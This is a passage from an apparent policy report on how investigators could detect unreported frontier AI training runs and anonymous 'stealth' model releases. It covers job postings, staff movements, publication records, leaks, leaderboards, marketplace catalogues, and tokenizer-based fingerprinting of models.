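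The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower method. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) separates people who build AI systems from people who use them. Experts labelled 1,023 US job postings by hand, giving most weight to the duties described. The researchers turned those judgements into more than 60 labelling rules, applied the rules to 50,000 postings, and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier found 1.6 million AI development postings between January 2010 and February 2026, whereas CSET's older method, based on occupations alone, found 80 million. Job titles were unreliable, since only 52% of data scientist postings were for building AI, compared with 94% of machine learning engineer postings.

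CSET tested the classifier on 108 postings and reports a recall of 95.6% and a precision of 86.0%. Those scores fit a test set with 45 real AI development jobs, if the classifier found 43 of them and wrongly flagged seven other postings. (The text also gives 45, but the results table swaps the two classes and gives 63.) With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, and the true precision from 74% to 93%. AI jobs also made up a far larger share of the test set than of the labour market, so the precision on ordinary postings could differ.

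Even a precise classifier can return far more errors than relevant postings when the target is one secret project. The Chinese developer DeepSeek credited 148 people with research and engineering on its V3 model. If an American project of that size advertised all 148 jobs in 2025, they would be 0.04% of the 331,445 postings that CSET counted for that year. At a precision of 86%, about 46,000 of those postings would be classification errors. An analyst therefore has to group the postings by employer and look for clusters of training jobs in unexpected places. CSET's classifier doesn't pick out training jobs, because it puts pre-training in the same category as building ordinary AI applications.

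Job postings can make a company look busier or quieter than it is. Employers leave advertisements online after filling the job, or post speculative ones to collect applications. Lightcast itself warns in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* that some employers use AI buzzwords without clear meaning, while others retrain their own staff and post nothing. Private recruitment is a more serious problem, because a developer that wants to stay hidden can ask its engineers to recommend former colleagues, and none of those hires will appear in any dataset. Outsourcing also hides staff. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce and label training data, but Denain and Hutcheson note that other laboratories tend to contract this work out or recruit for it less visibly.

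Coverage also varies by country. CSET's figures cover only the United States, so they omit teams recruiting in Hangzhou or Abu Dhabi. Someone who searches worldwide with mostly American data will find mostly American companies, and may wrongly take this as evidence that most developers are American.

No published study appears to have tested whether hiring data predicts model releases. A fair test would cover every large model released over several years and compare the developers' job postings from the twelve months before each release with postings from similar organisations that released none. Without that comparison group, nobody can tell how many companies hire the same specialists but never train a large model.

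Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of the 400 organisations on a watchlist are training a model above 10^25 FLOP, and that a moderately good hiring test catches 16 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 380. The analyst would have 54 names to examine instead of 400, but the shortlist would omit four real developers. Analysts should therefore use hiring data to decide whom to examine first, but should not remove an organisation from the watchlist because it has no suspicious vacancies.

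### Following people instead of vacancies

Few people have the experience to run a frontier training job, so it may be easier to watch them than to watch every employer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on such research. Scher's estimates of the number of relevant people range from thousands, counting only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer, and he considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure. CSET estimates that 519,000 people in the United States alone develop AI systems of any kind.

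The most telling pattern is several experienced people leaving a known laboratory for the same little-known employer within a few months. One departure is weak evidence, but someone who has led a large training run can bring both the method and former colleagues. The leader of the team behind Hunter Alpha, a model that first appeared under a codename, came from DeepSeek. Career profiles show such moves only if people update them. CSET notes that its data leave out workers without a digital presence, and someone who joins a covert project has good reason to keep the old employer listed.

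Papers are another source, because they list their authors and where the authors work. The best-known study of this kind is *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, Hoover Institution at Stanford, 2025). Zegart and Johnston looked up the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to January 2025 in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that groups each researcher's papers under a single record. They matched 211 people and found past or present affiliations for 201.

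Of those 201, 111 (55%) had only ever had Chinese affiliations, and 49 (24%) had at some point had an American one. Thirty-one people had worked on all five papers. The median researcher had 249 citations, not far below the 338 for the team credited on OpenAI's o1 model, although the press had portrayed DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that added two later papers, bringing the pool to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only ever had Chinese ones. The number who had worked on all seven papers was still 31.

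Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released the models, so we can't tell from their study whether anyone could have predicted DeepSeek's success from staff records. The study does show that the group to watch can be small. An analyst can follow 31 people by hand, and would notice if five of them turned up together at another company.

The career histories may contain errors. The study's list of American institutions includes Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer, a cancer centre and ORCID, the registry that issues identity numbers to researchers. OpenAlex probably merged some DeepSeek authors with other researchers of the same name, though a few may have worked in medicine. According to the same data, 15 authors were at American institutions in 2025, although all had recently signed a DeepSeek paper. If mergers with foreign namesakes are common, the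 true share of careers spent entirely in China is higher than 55%.

Others have found the same kinds of error. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) checked 900 scientists each from China, the United States and Europe. In OpenAlex, 87 of the Chinese scientists had more than one record and 72 had none, compared with 54 and 108 of the Americans. In Clarivate's database, 40 records combined several people from the Chinese sample, compared with five for the American sample. Zhao and Chen blame the Latin spelling of Chinese names, which makes many different names look identical. They sampled authors in leading journals, and AI researchers mostly publish elsewhere, so the rates may not apply to them. The problem persists. *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), posted on OpenAlex's user forum in May 2026,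 describes a record that seemed to combine a paper's author with a biomedical researcher.

OpenAlex is therefore good enough for statements about a team of 200, where some errors cancel out, but not for claiming that a particular person has moved to a particular company. Before making that claim, an analyst should check the person's own web page, a conference programme or a recent paper with a current email address.

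### Traces in papers and code

A paper can reveal far more about a developer than who wrote it. The abstracts of DeepSeek's reports give the number of parameters and training tokens for three successive models, which is all that the formula 6 × P × D requires:

| Model | Paper | Authors | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Compute from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 86 | 67 billion | 2 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 FLOP |
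| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 156 | 21 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 197 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

All three models are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, V3 by a factor of three. But compute had grown fourfold in eleven months, and at that pace the next model would pass the threshold around September 2025. Anyone who had read the first two papers could have put DeepSeek on a watchlist in the spring of 2024, long before the stock market reacted. This was possible because DeepSeek chose to publish the numbers. Many developers leave them out, so analysts have to rely on smaller clues.

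If several authors on a distributed-training paper give a property company or an unknown start-up as their affiliation, that company belongs on the list of possible developers. Acknowledgements are also useful, because academic authors usually thank whoever provided the computing power, and many public computing centres keep public records of grants of millions of chip-hours. Authors may also compare their method on several models and call one of them "internal" or "our larger model". That model existed at the time of the test, but it may be a small experiment or an early copy of something now on sale.

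Public code sometimes gives earlier warning. A developer that plans to let others download a model wants popular software to run it from the first day, so its engineers add support in advance. Each change they submit, called a commit, carries a date and an account name, and may include the new model's name, number of layers and other dimensions. Those dimensions can be used to estimate the parameter count but not the number of training tokens. Most of these commits are for models that are weeks from release, and a developer with no plan to share a model has no reason to make them.

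A new training method is weak evidence that its developer has trained a frontier model. Scher cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 needed less than eight H100s' worth of computing power to develop, which is within reach of a university group. A paper that reports how a method behaves in very large runs is stronger evidence, because nobody can measure that without doing such runs. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency collects and analyses scientific literature when it checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material, and he expects the same practice to work against AI developers who break rules without hiding their research.

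### Announcements that reveal an unreleased model

Developers often disclose a hidden model themselves because they want credit for what it did. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It said it would not release a model of that mathematical strength for several months. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute it had used to train the model.

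Anthropic made several such disclosures in 2026. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that in August an unreleased research version of Claude wrote a paper on the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic said the result raised a lower bound from the 41.6% mathematicians had reached to 67.2%. In September, the company published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, crediting a "general-purpose internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* dates the work to 7 to 17 August.

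The most precisely dated case involves the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled it, signed "Claude, Anthropic". According to the paper's closing note, as described in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Claude research model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed it. The paper also mentions that on 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction taken from an OpenAI result. If that was the same model, it was in use at least 27 days before the public heard of it. Had the EU's duty applied to it, the two-week deadline would have passed before the paper appeared.

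The proof is sound. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the computer-checked version and ran it through three independent checking programs. But a correct proof doesn't show which model found it, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for that.

An "internal research model" could be a separate model with its own large training run, an early copy of a model that Anthropic later sold, or a released model with extra training in mathematics. Anthropic's comparison with Fable 5.1 for the Fermat work fits either of the last two. Of the four things a finding needs, these announcements establish that a model exists and who developed it, but not how much compute was used or whether any law applied.

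It is harder to draw conclusions when a developer publishes a remarkable result and doesn't say which model produced it. To test whether a released model could have done it, an analyst has to give the best released models the same problem, with similar tools and a similar amount of computing. The Fermat proof took a team of agents about six billion output tokens. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, one attempt to repeat it would cost $150,000, and a failed attempt could mean only that Anthropic had organised its agents better. People may also have contributed more than the paper reports. An unexplained result is a good reason to ask the developer which model it used, but it rarely justifies a stronger conclusion.

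### Accidental disclosure

Sometimes a company reveals a model by mistake. Fortune reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post in a data store that anyone could search (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). The draft described a model called Claude Mythos, which Anthropic said it had finished training, and placed it in a new tier above Opus, until then the company's most powerful. Two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, had separately found the material.

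Anthropic then told Fortune that it had trained a new model and was testing it with a small group of customers. This confirmation matters because a draft can describe a product that a company later abandons. A spokesperson called the model "the most capable we've built to date", but its name and the claim that it scored higher on tests than Claude Opus 4.6 appeared only in the draft. Nolan's report gives no figure for training compute, so investigators learned the same two facts from the leak as they would have from a mathematical announcement.

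*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the leak to the software behind Anthropic's website, which made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Close to 3,000 unpublished files had accumulated there, most of them images and banners. Apple made a similar mistake in 2018, when a file on its website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch. Nolan expects such finds to become easier because AI coding tools can search exposed files automatically. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes a second accident at Anthropic within days, but that one exposed the code of a product already on sale.

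Leaks like the Mythos one are more likely to expose models that the developer plans to release. Anthropic had written a launch announcement because it intended to launch, and customers already had access. A developer that wants to keep a model for its own staff writes no launch page, so there is less to find unless there is a whistleblower or a much worse security failure. Investigators should take legal advice before they search exposed storage, because a missing password doesn't make access lawful everywhere.

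### When a group stops publishing

A halt in publication can be evidence of a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American journals. He correctly concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. His evidence was unusually good because researchers across a whole field had stopped publishing at once, at many universities that normally competed to publish, and few things other than government secrecy could have caused that. When a single AI company stops publishing, the evidence is weaker because there are many possible causes.

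A simple calculation can at least tell whether a silence is unusual. If a group publishes at random at an average rate of r papers a month, the chance of seeing none in t months is:

P = e^(−r × t)

The Hoover Institution's two studies count five major DeepSeek papers in the twelve months to January 2025, then none until December 2025. With r at 5/12 papers a month and t at 11 months, the chance of such a gap is about 1%. An analyst in November 2025 could reasonably have concluded that something had changed at DeepSeek. The company had been developing models, as one would expect, and it published them, with a paper on a new model, V3.2, and another on V4 in April 2026.

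The 1% figure is also too low. DeepSeek's major papers accompany its models and tend to come in pairs, as V3 and R1 did within about a month, so long gaps are more common than the formula implies. DeepSeek may also have published lesser papers in the interval. And if a group publishes only when it finishes a model, every large project will begin with a period without papers, whether the group later releases the model, abandons it or keeps it private.

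A research group may also stop publishing for reasons unrelated to a hidden model. The company may decide that its methods are worth more as trade secrets, as several large developers have done. The group's leading authors may have left, or its engineers may be busy with a product. The group may also only appear to have stopped because a catalogue has filed its new papers under the wrong person. An analyst can check some of these explanations by finding out where the researchers work now. If they have begun to publish from other institutions, the group has probably broken up. If they are still at the company, and it is renting more chips and advertising for reliability engineers, a large training project becomes more likely, though the company may plan to announce it.

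Author lists may become less useful as AI systems do more of the research. The invariant subspace paper names no human author, so a search of staff records would not have connected it with anyone at Anthropic. Scher expects AI systems to take over a large share of AI research within several years. A developer that relied on such systems could train a frontier model with fewer specialists than DeepSeek's 148, and would advertise fewer jobs.

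## Watching leaderboards and model marketplaces for unnamed entries

In a stealth release, the developer hides only its own name, so finding the model requires only regular checks of the places where such models appear, not leaks or staff records. These places are mainly websites where people vote on anonymous answers and marketplaces that offer many companies' models through one interface.

### What the operators publish and what they know

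On a blind-comparison site, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site then shows both names, though for an unreleased model the name may be only a codename. From many thousands of votes it calculates a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. The gap between two ratings gives the chance that people will prefer model A to model B:

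P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

Arena, formerly LMArena, is the best-known of these sites and publishes ratings for released models. Developers arrange tests of codenamed models with Arena, so the company knows who made them, but an outsider sees a codename only when it happens to come up in a comparison. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a page of investor research, reports more than 300 pre-release tests on Arena and more than 400 public models evaluated. Those tests may involve fewer than 300 hidden models, since a developer may test many versions of the same one.

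OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models. A typical stealth listing, such as OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), has a release date, a short description, a traffic chart, a note on what the provider does with users' prompts, and the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). OpenRouter's machine-readable catalogue adds the maximum length of an answer, the types of input and the available settings. Listings usually leave out the model's size, how the developer trained it and how it scored on tests.

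OpenRouter often knows who provides an unnamed model but doesn't publish it. Its *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) lets it withhold a provider's name and origin if the provider asks. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), a blog post from a maker of coding tools, describes one such case, a model that OpenAI offered for a two-week trial. OpenRouter's staff knew whose model it was and expected skilled users to work it out too, and they did.

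A regulator with the power to demand records could therefore get a provider's name from the operator. However, the provider might not be the developer, because OpenRouter's terms allow providers to offer models licensed from someone else.

### A daily routine

The first job is to save a copy of the catalogue every day, because some models stay anonymous for less than a week. If a model is anonymous for five days, weekly copies have a 71% chance of showing it while it is anonymous, and monthly copies have a 17% chance.

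Specifications also change after launch. Polaris Alpha appeared with a context window of 262,144 tokens and turned out to be OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for which the official figure was 400,000. In *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, Xi (2026) compared seven anonymous listings with the models they turned out to be. Only one matched exactly against current catalogue entries, but five did after Xi switched to the official specifications from launch. The Internet Archive keeps public copies of many listings, but not all. Xi had to leave out one codename, Sonoma Sky Alpha, because nobody had archived its specifications.

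Next, the analyst compares each day's copy with the previous one and flags every new entry without a known developer. Searching for the word "stealth" would miss some of these. In April 2026, OpenRouter listed Owl Alpha under its own name and didn't mention an anonymous provider in the description, but the model was LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Other marketplaces also need watching, such as OpenCode Zen, which has the longest-running anonymous model, Big Pickle.

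Investigators also need to clear a flag once a developer claims the model. Z.ai claimed Ox Alpha in August 2026, and OpenRouter put a notice at the top of the model's page but left the old description below it. In early November, OpenRouter's summary list, *Stealth*, still showed that description, in which the provider "has chosen to remain anonymous". A program that read only descriptions would have kept Ox Alpha on the list of open cases for more than two months. Developers' release notes are a better place to look for these claims, and Xi suggests searching them for phrases such as "early anonymous version" and "early snapshot".

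For each flagged entry, the analyst records the exact context window, maximum answer length, accepted inputs, settings, price and data terms. The analyst also saves some of the model's answers, because access can end without notice. Statements about geography need careful reading. For example, Ox Alpha's page lists the model as unavailable through "EU in-region routing", which seems to refer to where computers process requests. This doesn't show that EU customers were unable to use the model, so it can't settle whether the model was on the EU market.

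The last step is to compare the model's scores with those of known models. Small tests often cause false excitement. According to SiliconANGLE, a developer ran Ox Alpha on ten software tasks and scored it above 80%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 65% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol got 52%. On the full set of tasks, Ox Alpha came out roughly level with GPT-5.6-sol. The developer had warned that ten tasks were too few. A model that solves 52% of such tasks in the long run will solve eight or more out of ten about 7% of the time. When hundreds of people try a new model in its first days, some will get a score that high by luck, and people share those scores rather than the ordinary ones.

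Anyone who plans to run tests should read the marketplace's terms first. OpenRouter's terms forbid reverse engineering stealth models, using them excessively, and publishing "confidential technical information" about their performance. Saving the public catalogue carries less risk because it doesn't involve using the models.

### Twenty releases from nine vendors

Xi counted 20 stealth releases from nine vendors on three channels from 2025 to August 2026. At least three more followed on OpenRouter by early November. The table lists some of the better-documented cases.

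| Codename | Listed | Developer named | Developer and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | April 2025 | April 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-4.1 |
| Big Pickle | 18 November 2025 | Not by 28 August 2026 | Unknown |
| Pony Alpha | February 2026 | Five days later | Zhipu (Z.ai), GLM-5 |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Pro |
| Owl Alpha | 28 April 2026 | By August 2026 | Meituan, LongCat-2.0 |
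| Ox Alpha | 20 August 2026 | 26 August 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai), GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Union Alpha | 16 September 2026 | By early November 2026 | Unbiased, Pareto |
| Space Bunny Alpha | 23 September 2026 | By early November 2026 | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash |
| Crouton Alpha | 3 November 2026 | Not by early November 2026 | Unknown |

One model can have several codenames, so counting codenames can overstate the number of models. Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha were both GPT-4.1, and Sonoma Sky Alpha and Sonoma Dusk Alpha were both xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Some codenames also belong to models that are not frontier models. Andromeda Alpha, for example, was Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 VL, from a line of small models.

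### Hunter Alpha, which many people took for DeepSeek's

Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter on 11 March 2026, while many people were waiting for DeepSeek's V4. A Reuters report carried by The Standard lists the clues that led users to connect the two. Hunter Alpha was listed as having one trillion parameters and a context window of up to a million tokens, which resembled what Chinese media expected of V4. It was also free and could reason at length. In Reuters' tests, its responses described it as a Chinese model and gave its training cutoff as May 2025, the same month that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave, but it refused to name its developer.

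Another clue was how the model reasoned. AI engineer Daniel Dewhurst told Reuters that reasoning style is hard to disguise and tends to reflect a model's training (Jungco, 2026, *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz*).

On 18 March Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early internal test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro. By then Hunter Alpha had processed more than a trillion tokens and topped OpenRouter's usage charts.

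All of those clues fitted DeepSeek, but most of them also fitted other developers. In the OpenRouter catalogue that Xi saved that August, 48 of the 422 models had exactly the same context window as Hunter Alpha. A training cut-off in May 2025 fits any developer that collected its data at about that time, and the cut-off a model reports is often wrong. The reasoning style could also fit Xiaomi, because the head of its team, Luo Fuli, had previously worked on DeepSeek's R1 and may have brought some of its methods to Xiaomi.

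A rough calculation with invented figures shows how little such clues can prove. Suppose ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, were equally likely to have made the model, so DeepSeek starts at 10%. Suppose also that three independent clues were each twice as likely to appear if the model was DeepSeek's. Together, the clues multiply the odds by eight, from 1 to 9 to 8 to 9, which raises the probability to 47%. The real clues were not even independent, since a developer that trains a very large model will often give it a large context window.

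Umur Ozkul, who runs independent AI tests, thought the speculation that Hunter Alpha came from DeepSeek was understandable, but pointed out that Hunter Alpha's architecture did not fully match DeepSeek's known models. He was right to doubt the speculation, and his comparison was better than most people's because he used models DeepSeek had already released, while others relied on rumours about V4. His comparison was not decisive, because DeepSeek could have changed its architecture for a new generation.

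People also considered too few candidates. A watchlist of only AI companies would have left out Xiaomi, a phone maker, however good the analysis of the clues. An analyst with a broader list who also tracked staff moves could at least have considered Xiaomi, which had hired a former DeepSeek researcher.

### HappyHorse and the video leaderboards

HappyHorse, a model that generates video, topped a video leaderboard before Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, claimed the model as its own. The ranking showed that somebody had built a very good video model, and anyone on the site could compare its clips with its rivals' clips. But voters judge how a clip looks and how well it follows the request, and their votes don't reveal who trained the model or how much computing power the training took.

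Video leaderboards are still worth checking every day. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines treat a text-to-video model as a general-purpose model once its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP. The threshold for notification is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP. A high rank on a video leaderboard is a reason to estimate the model's training compute, but it can't replace that estimate. In this case, identifying Alibaba added little to the search, because a company with its data centres should already have been on any watchlist.

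### Union Alpha and the score that may not come from one model

OpenRouter added Union Alpha on 16 September 2026 and advertised "frontier-level performance". *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭！上线首日跑掉20亿Token，部分网友实测称性能直逼 Astra*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, pointed out that the listing gave no developer, size, training method or test scores. Some users thought the model wrote like OpenAI's models, while others connected it with Z.ai's GLM series after getting similar results from the two. These were guesses, and OpenRouter later identified the model as Pareto, from a company called Unbiased.

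A website called Union Alpha published a comparison on Terminal-Bench v4, a test of command-line work, that listed Union Alpha at about 51%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52% and 49% at two settings, GPT-6 Astra 54% and 59%, and Claude Opus 5 42%. Changing a setting can move one model's score by five points, so Union Alpha was in the same range as Fable 5.1 and perhaps not far behind Astra.

Union Alpha looked less impressive on another test that 华尔街见闻 describes. It passed 136 of 157 items, one fewer than a version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that the testers ran on their own hardware and four more than a preview of the model Hy4. Chance could explain both gaps, because the statistical error on such a score is about four items. The test was probably too easy to separate a frontier model from a good smaller one.

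According to the same website, Union Alpha is an "orchestrator" that sends each request to several language models at once and merges their answers. If so, its score would not be evidence that anyone had trained a new frontier model.

There is a simple reason why combining models can work. If k models each solve a fraction p of the tasks, their failures are independent, and a judge always recognises a correct answer, the combined system solves:

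P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Three models that each solve 40% of tasks would together solve 78% if their failures were independent and a judge always picked the correct answer. Real systems gain much less, because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks and judges make mistakes. But even a modest gain could raise a group of second-tier models to the level of the best single model.

OpenRouter's *Fusion* is one such product. It sends a request to a panel of existing models, and a judge model writes the final answer from their responses. Customers pay the combined price of all those models and can look up which ones ran. A company can offer this without training a new model.

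It is unconfirmed whether Union Alpha works the same way, because no statement from Unbiased supports the website's description. The site doesn't name its owner, and it gives the model's future price as an estimate, which a developer would hardly need to do for its own product. One user found the model extremely slow, which could be because it waits for several models and then merges their answers, or because the server was busy.

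The expected price is another reason for caution. The site's guess was $1.50 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 5. A system that passed every request to several leading models at list price would lose money at $1.50, so either its components were cheap, someone was covering the loss, or the guess was wrong.

An investigator can't settle the question unless Unbiased names the component models or explains how it trained its own. If the system combines other companies' models, any duty to report those models most likely falls on those companies, because merging answers adds no training compute. Until Unbiased provides this information, the accurate entry for Union Alpha is "near-frontier score, developer named, number and origin of models unconfirmed".

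### Many private versions of one model

A blind-comparison site also lets a developer test several unreleased versions of a model, see how people rate each one, and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this practice on what was then LMArena. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before it released Llama 4, and argued that a few large developers gained an unfair advantage by choosing which scores to make public.

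The advantage exists even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some random error. Picking the highest of N ratings raises the expected result:

Expected best rating = true rating + m × s

Here s is the typical random error, and m grows with the number of versions, from zero for one version to about 0.85 for three, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. If the error is 10 points (an assumed figure), the best of 27 identical versions will appear about 20 points better than it is. That could move a model up several places where the ratings are close together. If the versions really differ, the developer also gains by learning which style voters like.

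Overcounting is the larger danger for someone looking for unregistered models. Developers usually make the versions they test by further training one large model in different ways, at a small fraction of the original cost, so 27 codenames in a month could come from only two or three original training runs. The published rating may also belong to a different version from the one people can download. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high rating for a version of Llama 4 that it had adjusted for conversation, but released a different version to the public.

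LMArena responded to that episode by updating its rules, and said Meta should have made clearer that the version was customised. When *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared later that month, LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. The practice continued, as Sacra's count of more than 300 pre-release tests shows. Investigators should therefore record an Arena codename as a version of some model, without assuming it is a separate model.

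### Why these cases say little about developers who hide

The developers in Xi's list wanted people to use their models. Stealth access on OpenRouter is free because the provider gets users' prompts and the model's answers, which it may keep and in some cases use for training. A codename also lets the developer collect reactions that aren't influenced by its reputation, and the mystery can bring free publicity. OpenRouter listed Crouton Alpha on 3 November 2026, and a copy of the list from early that month shows that the model had processed 1.04 trillion tokens. Once a developer has the feedback and attention, it has good reason to claim the model.

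Most of the precisely dated cases fit this pattern. Zhipu claimed Pony Alpha after five days and Ox Alpha after six, and Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha after seven. But an average of these figures would be misleading because it would leave out models that nobody has claimed. Big Pickle had been anonymous for 283 days when Xi last checked it. Two others, Cypher and Aurora, had already disappeared from their marketplace when Xi tried to identify them. Xi offered only a hypothesis about Cypher's origin and declined to name a developer for Aurora. Nobody can run new tests on a withdrawn model, so the only evidence left is what people saved while it was available.

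A developer that wants to stay hidden has little reason to put its model on a public marketplace at all. This limits the method's recall:

Recall = s × r

In this formula, s is the share of unregistered models that appear publicly without a developer's name, and r is the share of those that the daily routine catches. For example, with invented figures of 10% for s and 95% for r, the routine finds 9.5% of unregistered models. Xi's 20 cases can't be used to estimate s, because every one of them was public. They don't measure r well either, because Xi built the list from the same platforms an analyst would watch, so a release that left no trace there would be missing from both the list and the analyst's findings.

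Xi also notes that the identification method has so far been tested only on free anonymous models, not paid ones. A secretive developer that needed income could sell access to a few companies under contract, or build the model into a product with an ordinary brand name. Either way, no new entry without a named developer would appear in any catalogue.

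## Identifying the model behind an API

Asking an anonymous model who made it is unreliable, because operators of stealth models set them up to identify themselves only by codename. Users asked Ox Alpha, a model that appeared on OpenRouter in August 2026, about 300 times, and Xi found no credible answer among the results. The setting is easy to remove. After Z.ai claimed the model, Xi put the same questions to the public version, and it described itself as GLM from Z.ai.

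Models that do give a name often give the wrong one. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) put such questions to dozens of models. SOLAR, from a Korean company, answered that it was GPT-3, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. Only an early Mistral model correctly gave its exact version. Wrong names usually appear because developers train on text written by other companies' models, especially OpenAI's, and the new model learns to reproduce their names as well as their style.

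Investigators use fingerprinting to identify a model from measurable traits of its interface or answers. The result is an attribution, a graded conclusion about who made the model and which version it is. Xi uses four grades: the family (developer and generation), the version line, the variant, and the exact checkpoint (a particular saved copy of the model's parameters). Outsiders can rarely identify the checkpoint.

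### Archived specifications and the catalogue

Xi's protocol has four stages, and Xi applied all of them to Ox Alpha on 23 August 2026, while the model was still anonymous. The protocol starts with the specifications because those don't depend on how the model responds.

The first step is to recover the specifications listed at launch. Ox Alpha's listing gave a context window of 1,048,576 tokens and a maximum answer length of 131,072 tokens, and the model accepted text, images and video. Z.ai lists the finished product with a context window of 1,310,720 tokens, another case of specifications changing after launch.

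Xi later extended the comparison of launch listings with official specifications from seven models to ten. Seven matched, allowing for rounding in the official figures. Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha differed from GPT-4.1 by 0.1%, and Polaris Alpha remained the exception. None of the ten listings pointed to the wrong developer. But Xi knew the answers beforehand, and the sample could include only models with both an archived listing and a known developer. The check therefore supports the accuracy of listings but doesn't show how often the whole protocol would name the right developer.

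The next stage filters the marketplace's full catalogue by the launch specifications:

| Filter, applied in turn | Entries left |
|---|---|
| Whole OpenRouter catalogue | 422 |
| Context window of 1,048,576 tokens | 48 |
| Maximum answer of 131,072 tokens | 6 |
| Reasoning always on, at maximum effort by default | 3 |
| Accepts text, images and video | 1 |

The single entry left in the last row is almost certainly Ox Alpha's own listing, so it doesn't identify the model. Elsewhere in the paper, Xi gives the matching group as Ox Alpha, GLM-5.3 and "glm-latest", which looks like an alias for Z.ai's newest model, and the public GLM-5.3 did not accept video. The row above is more informative because, once Ox Alpha is excluded, both remaining entries point to Z.ai. As a precaution, Xi carried the group of six into the next stage, since a preview can differ from the finished model in any one setting.

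The model was GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not in the catalogue because Z.ai had not released it yet. Matching could only find its nearest relative, and it did so because Z.ai already sold a model with similar settings on OpenRouter. If Z.ai had been new to OpenRouter, the same filters would have returned nothing or another developer's model.

### The tokenizer test

A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers tend to keep the same one across several models, and it is hard to conceal, as davedean (2026) pointed out in *Identifying Pony Alpha* when checking an earlier stealth model that turned out to be GLM-5. Most APIs report each prompt's token count so that customers can check their bills, and these counts give evidence of the tokenizer because two tokenizers will usually cut a long text into different numbers of tokens.

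The reported number can't be compared directly, because the operator usually adds hidden text, such as instructions, before the user's prompt, and the count includes it. Subtraction solves this. Let T(x) be the number of tokens in a text x, let u be the user's prompt, and let h_A be the hidden text at endpoint A (an endpoint is one address at which a model can be reached). Endpoint A then reports:

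R_A(u) = T(h_A) + T(u)

If endpoint B uses the same tokenizer with its own hidden text h_B, it reports:

R_B(u) = T(h_B) + T(u)

Subtracting one from the other gives:

R_A(u) − R_B(u) = T(h_A) − T(h_B)

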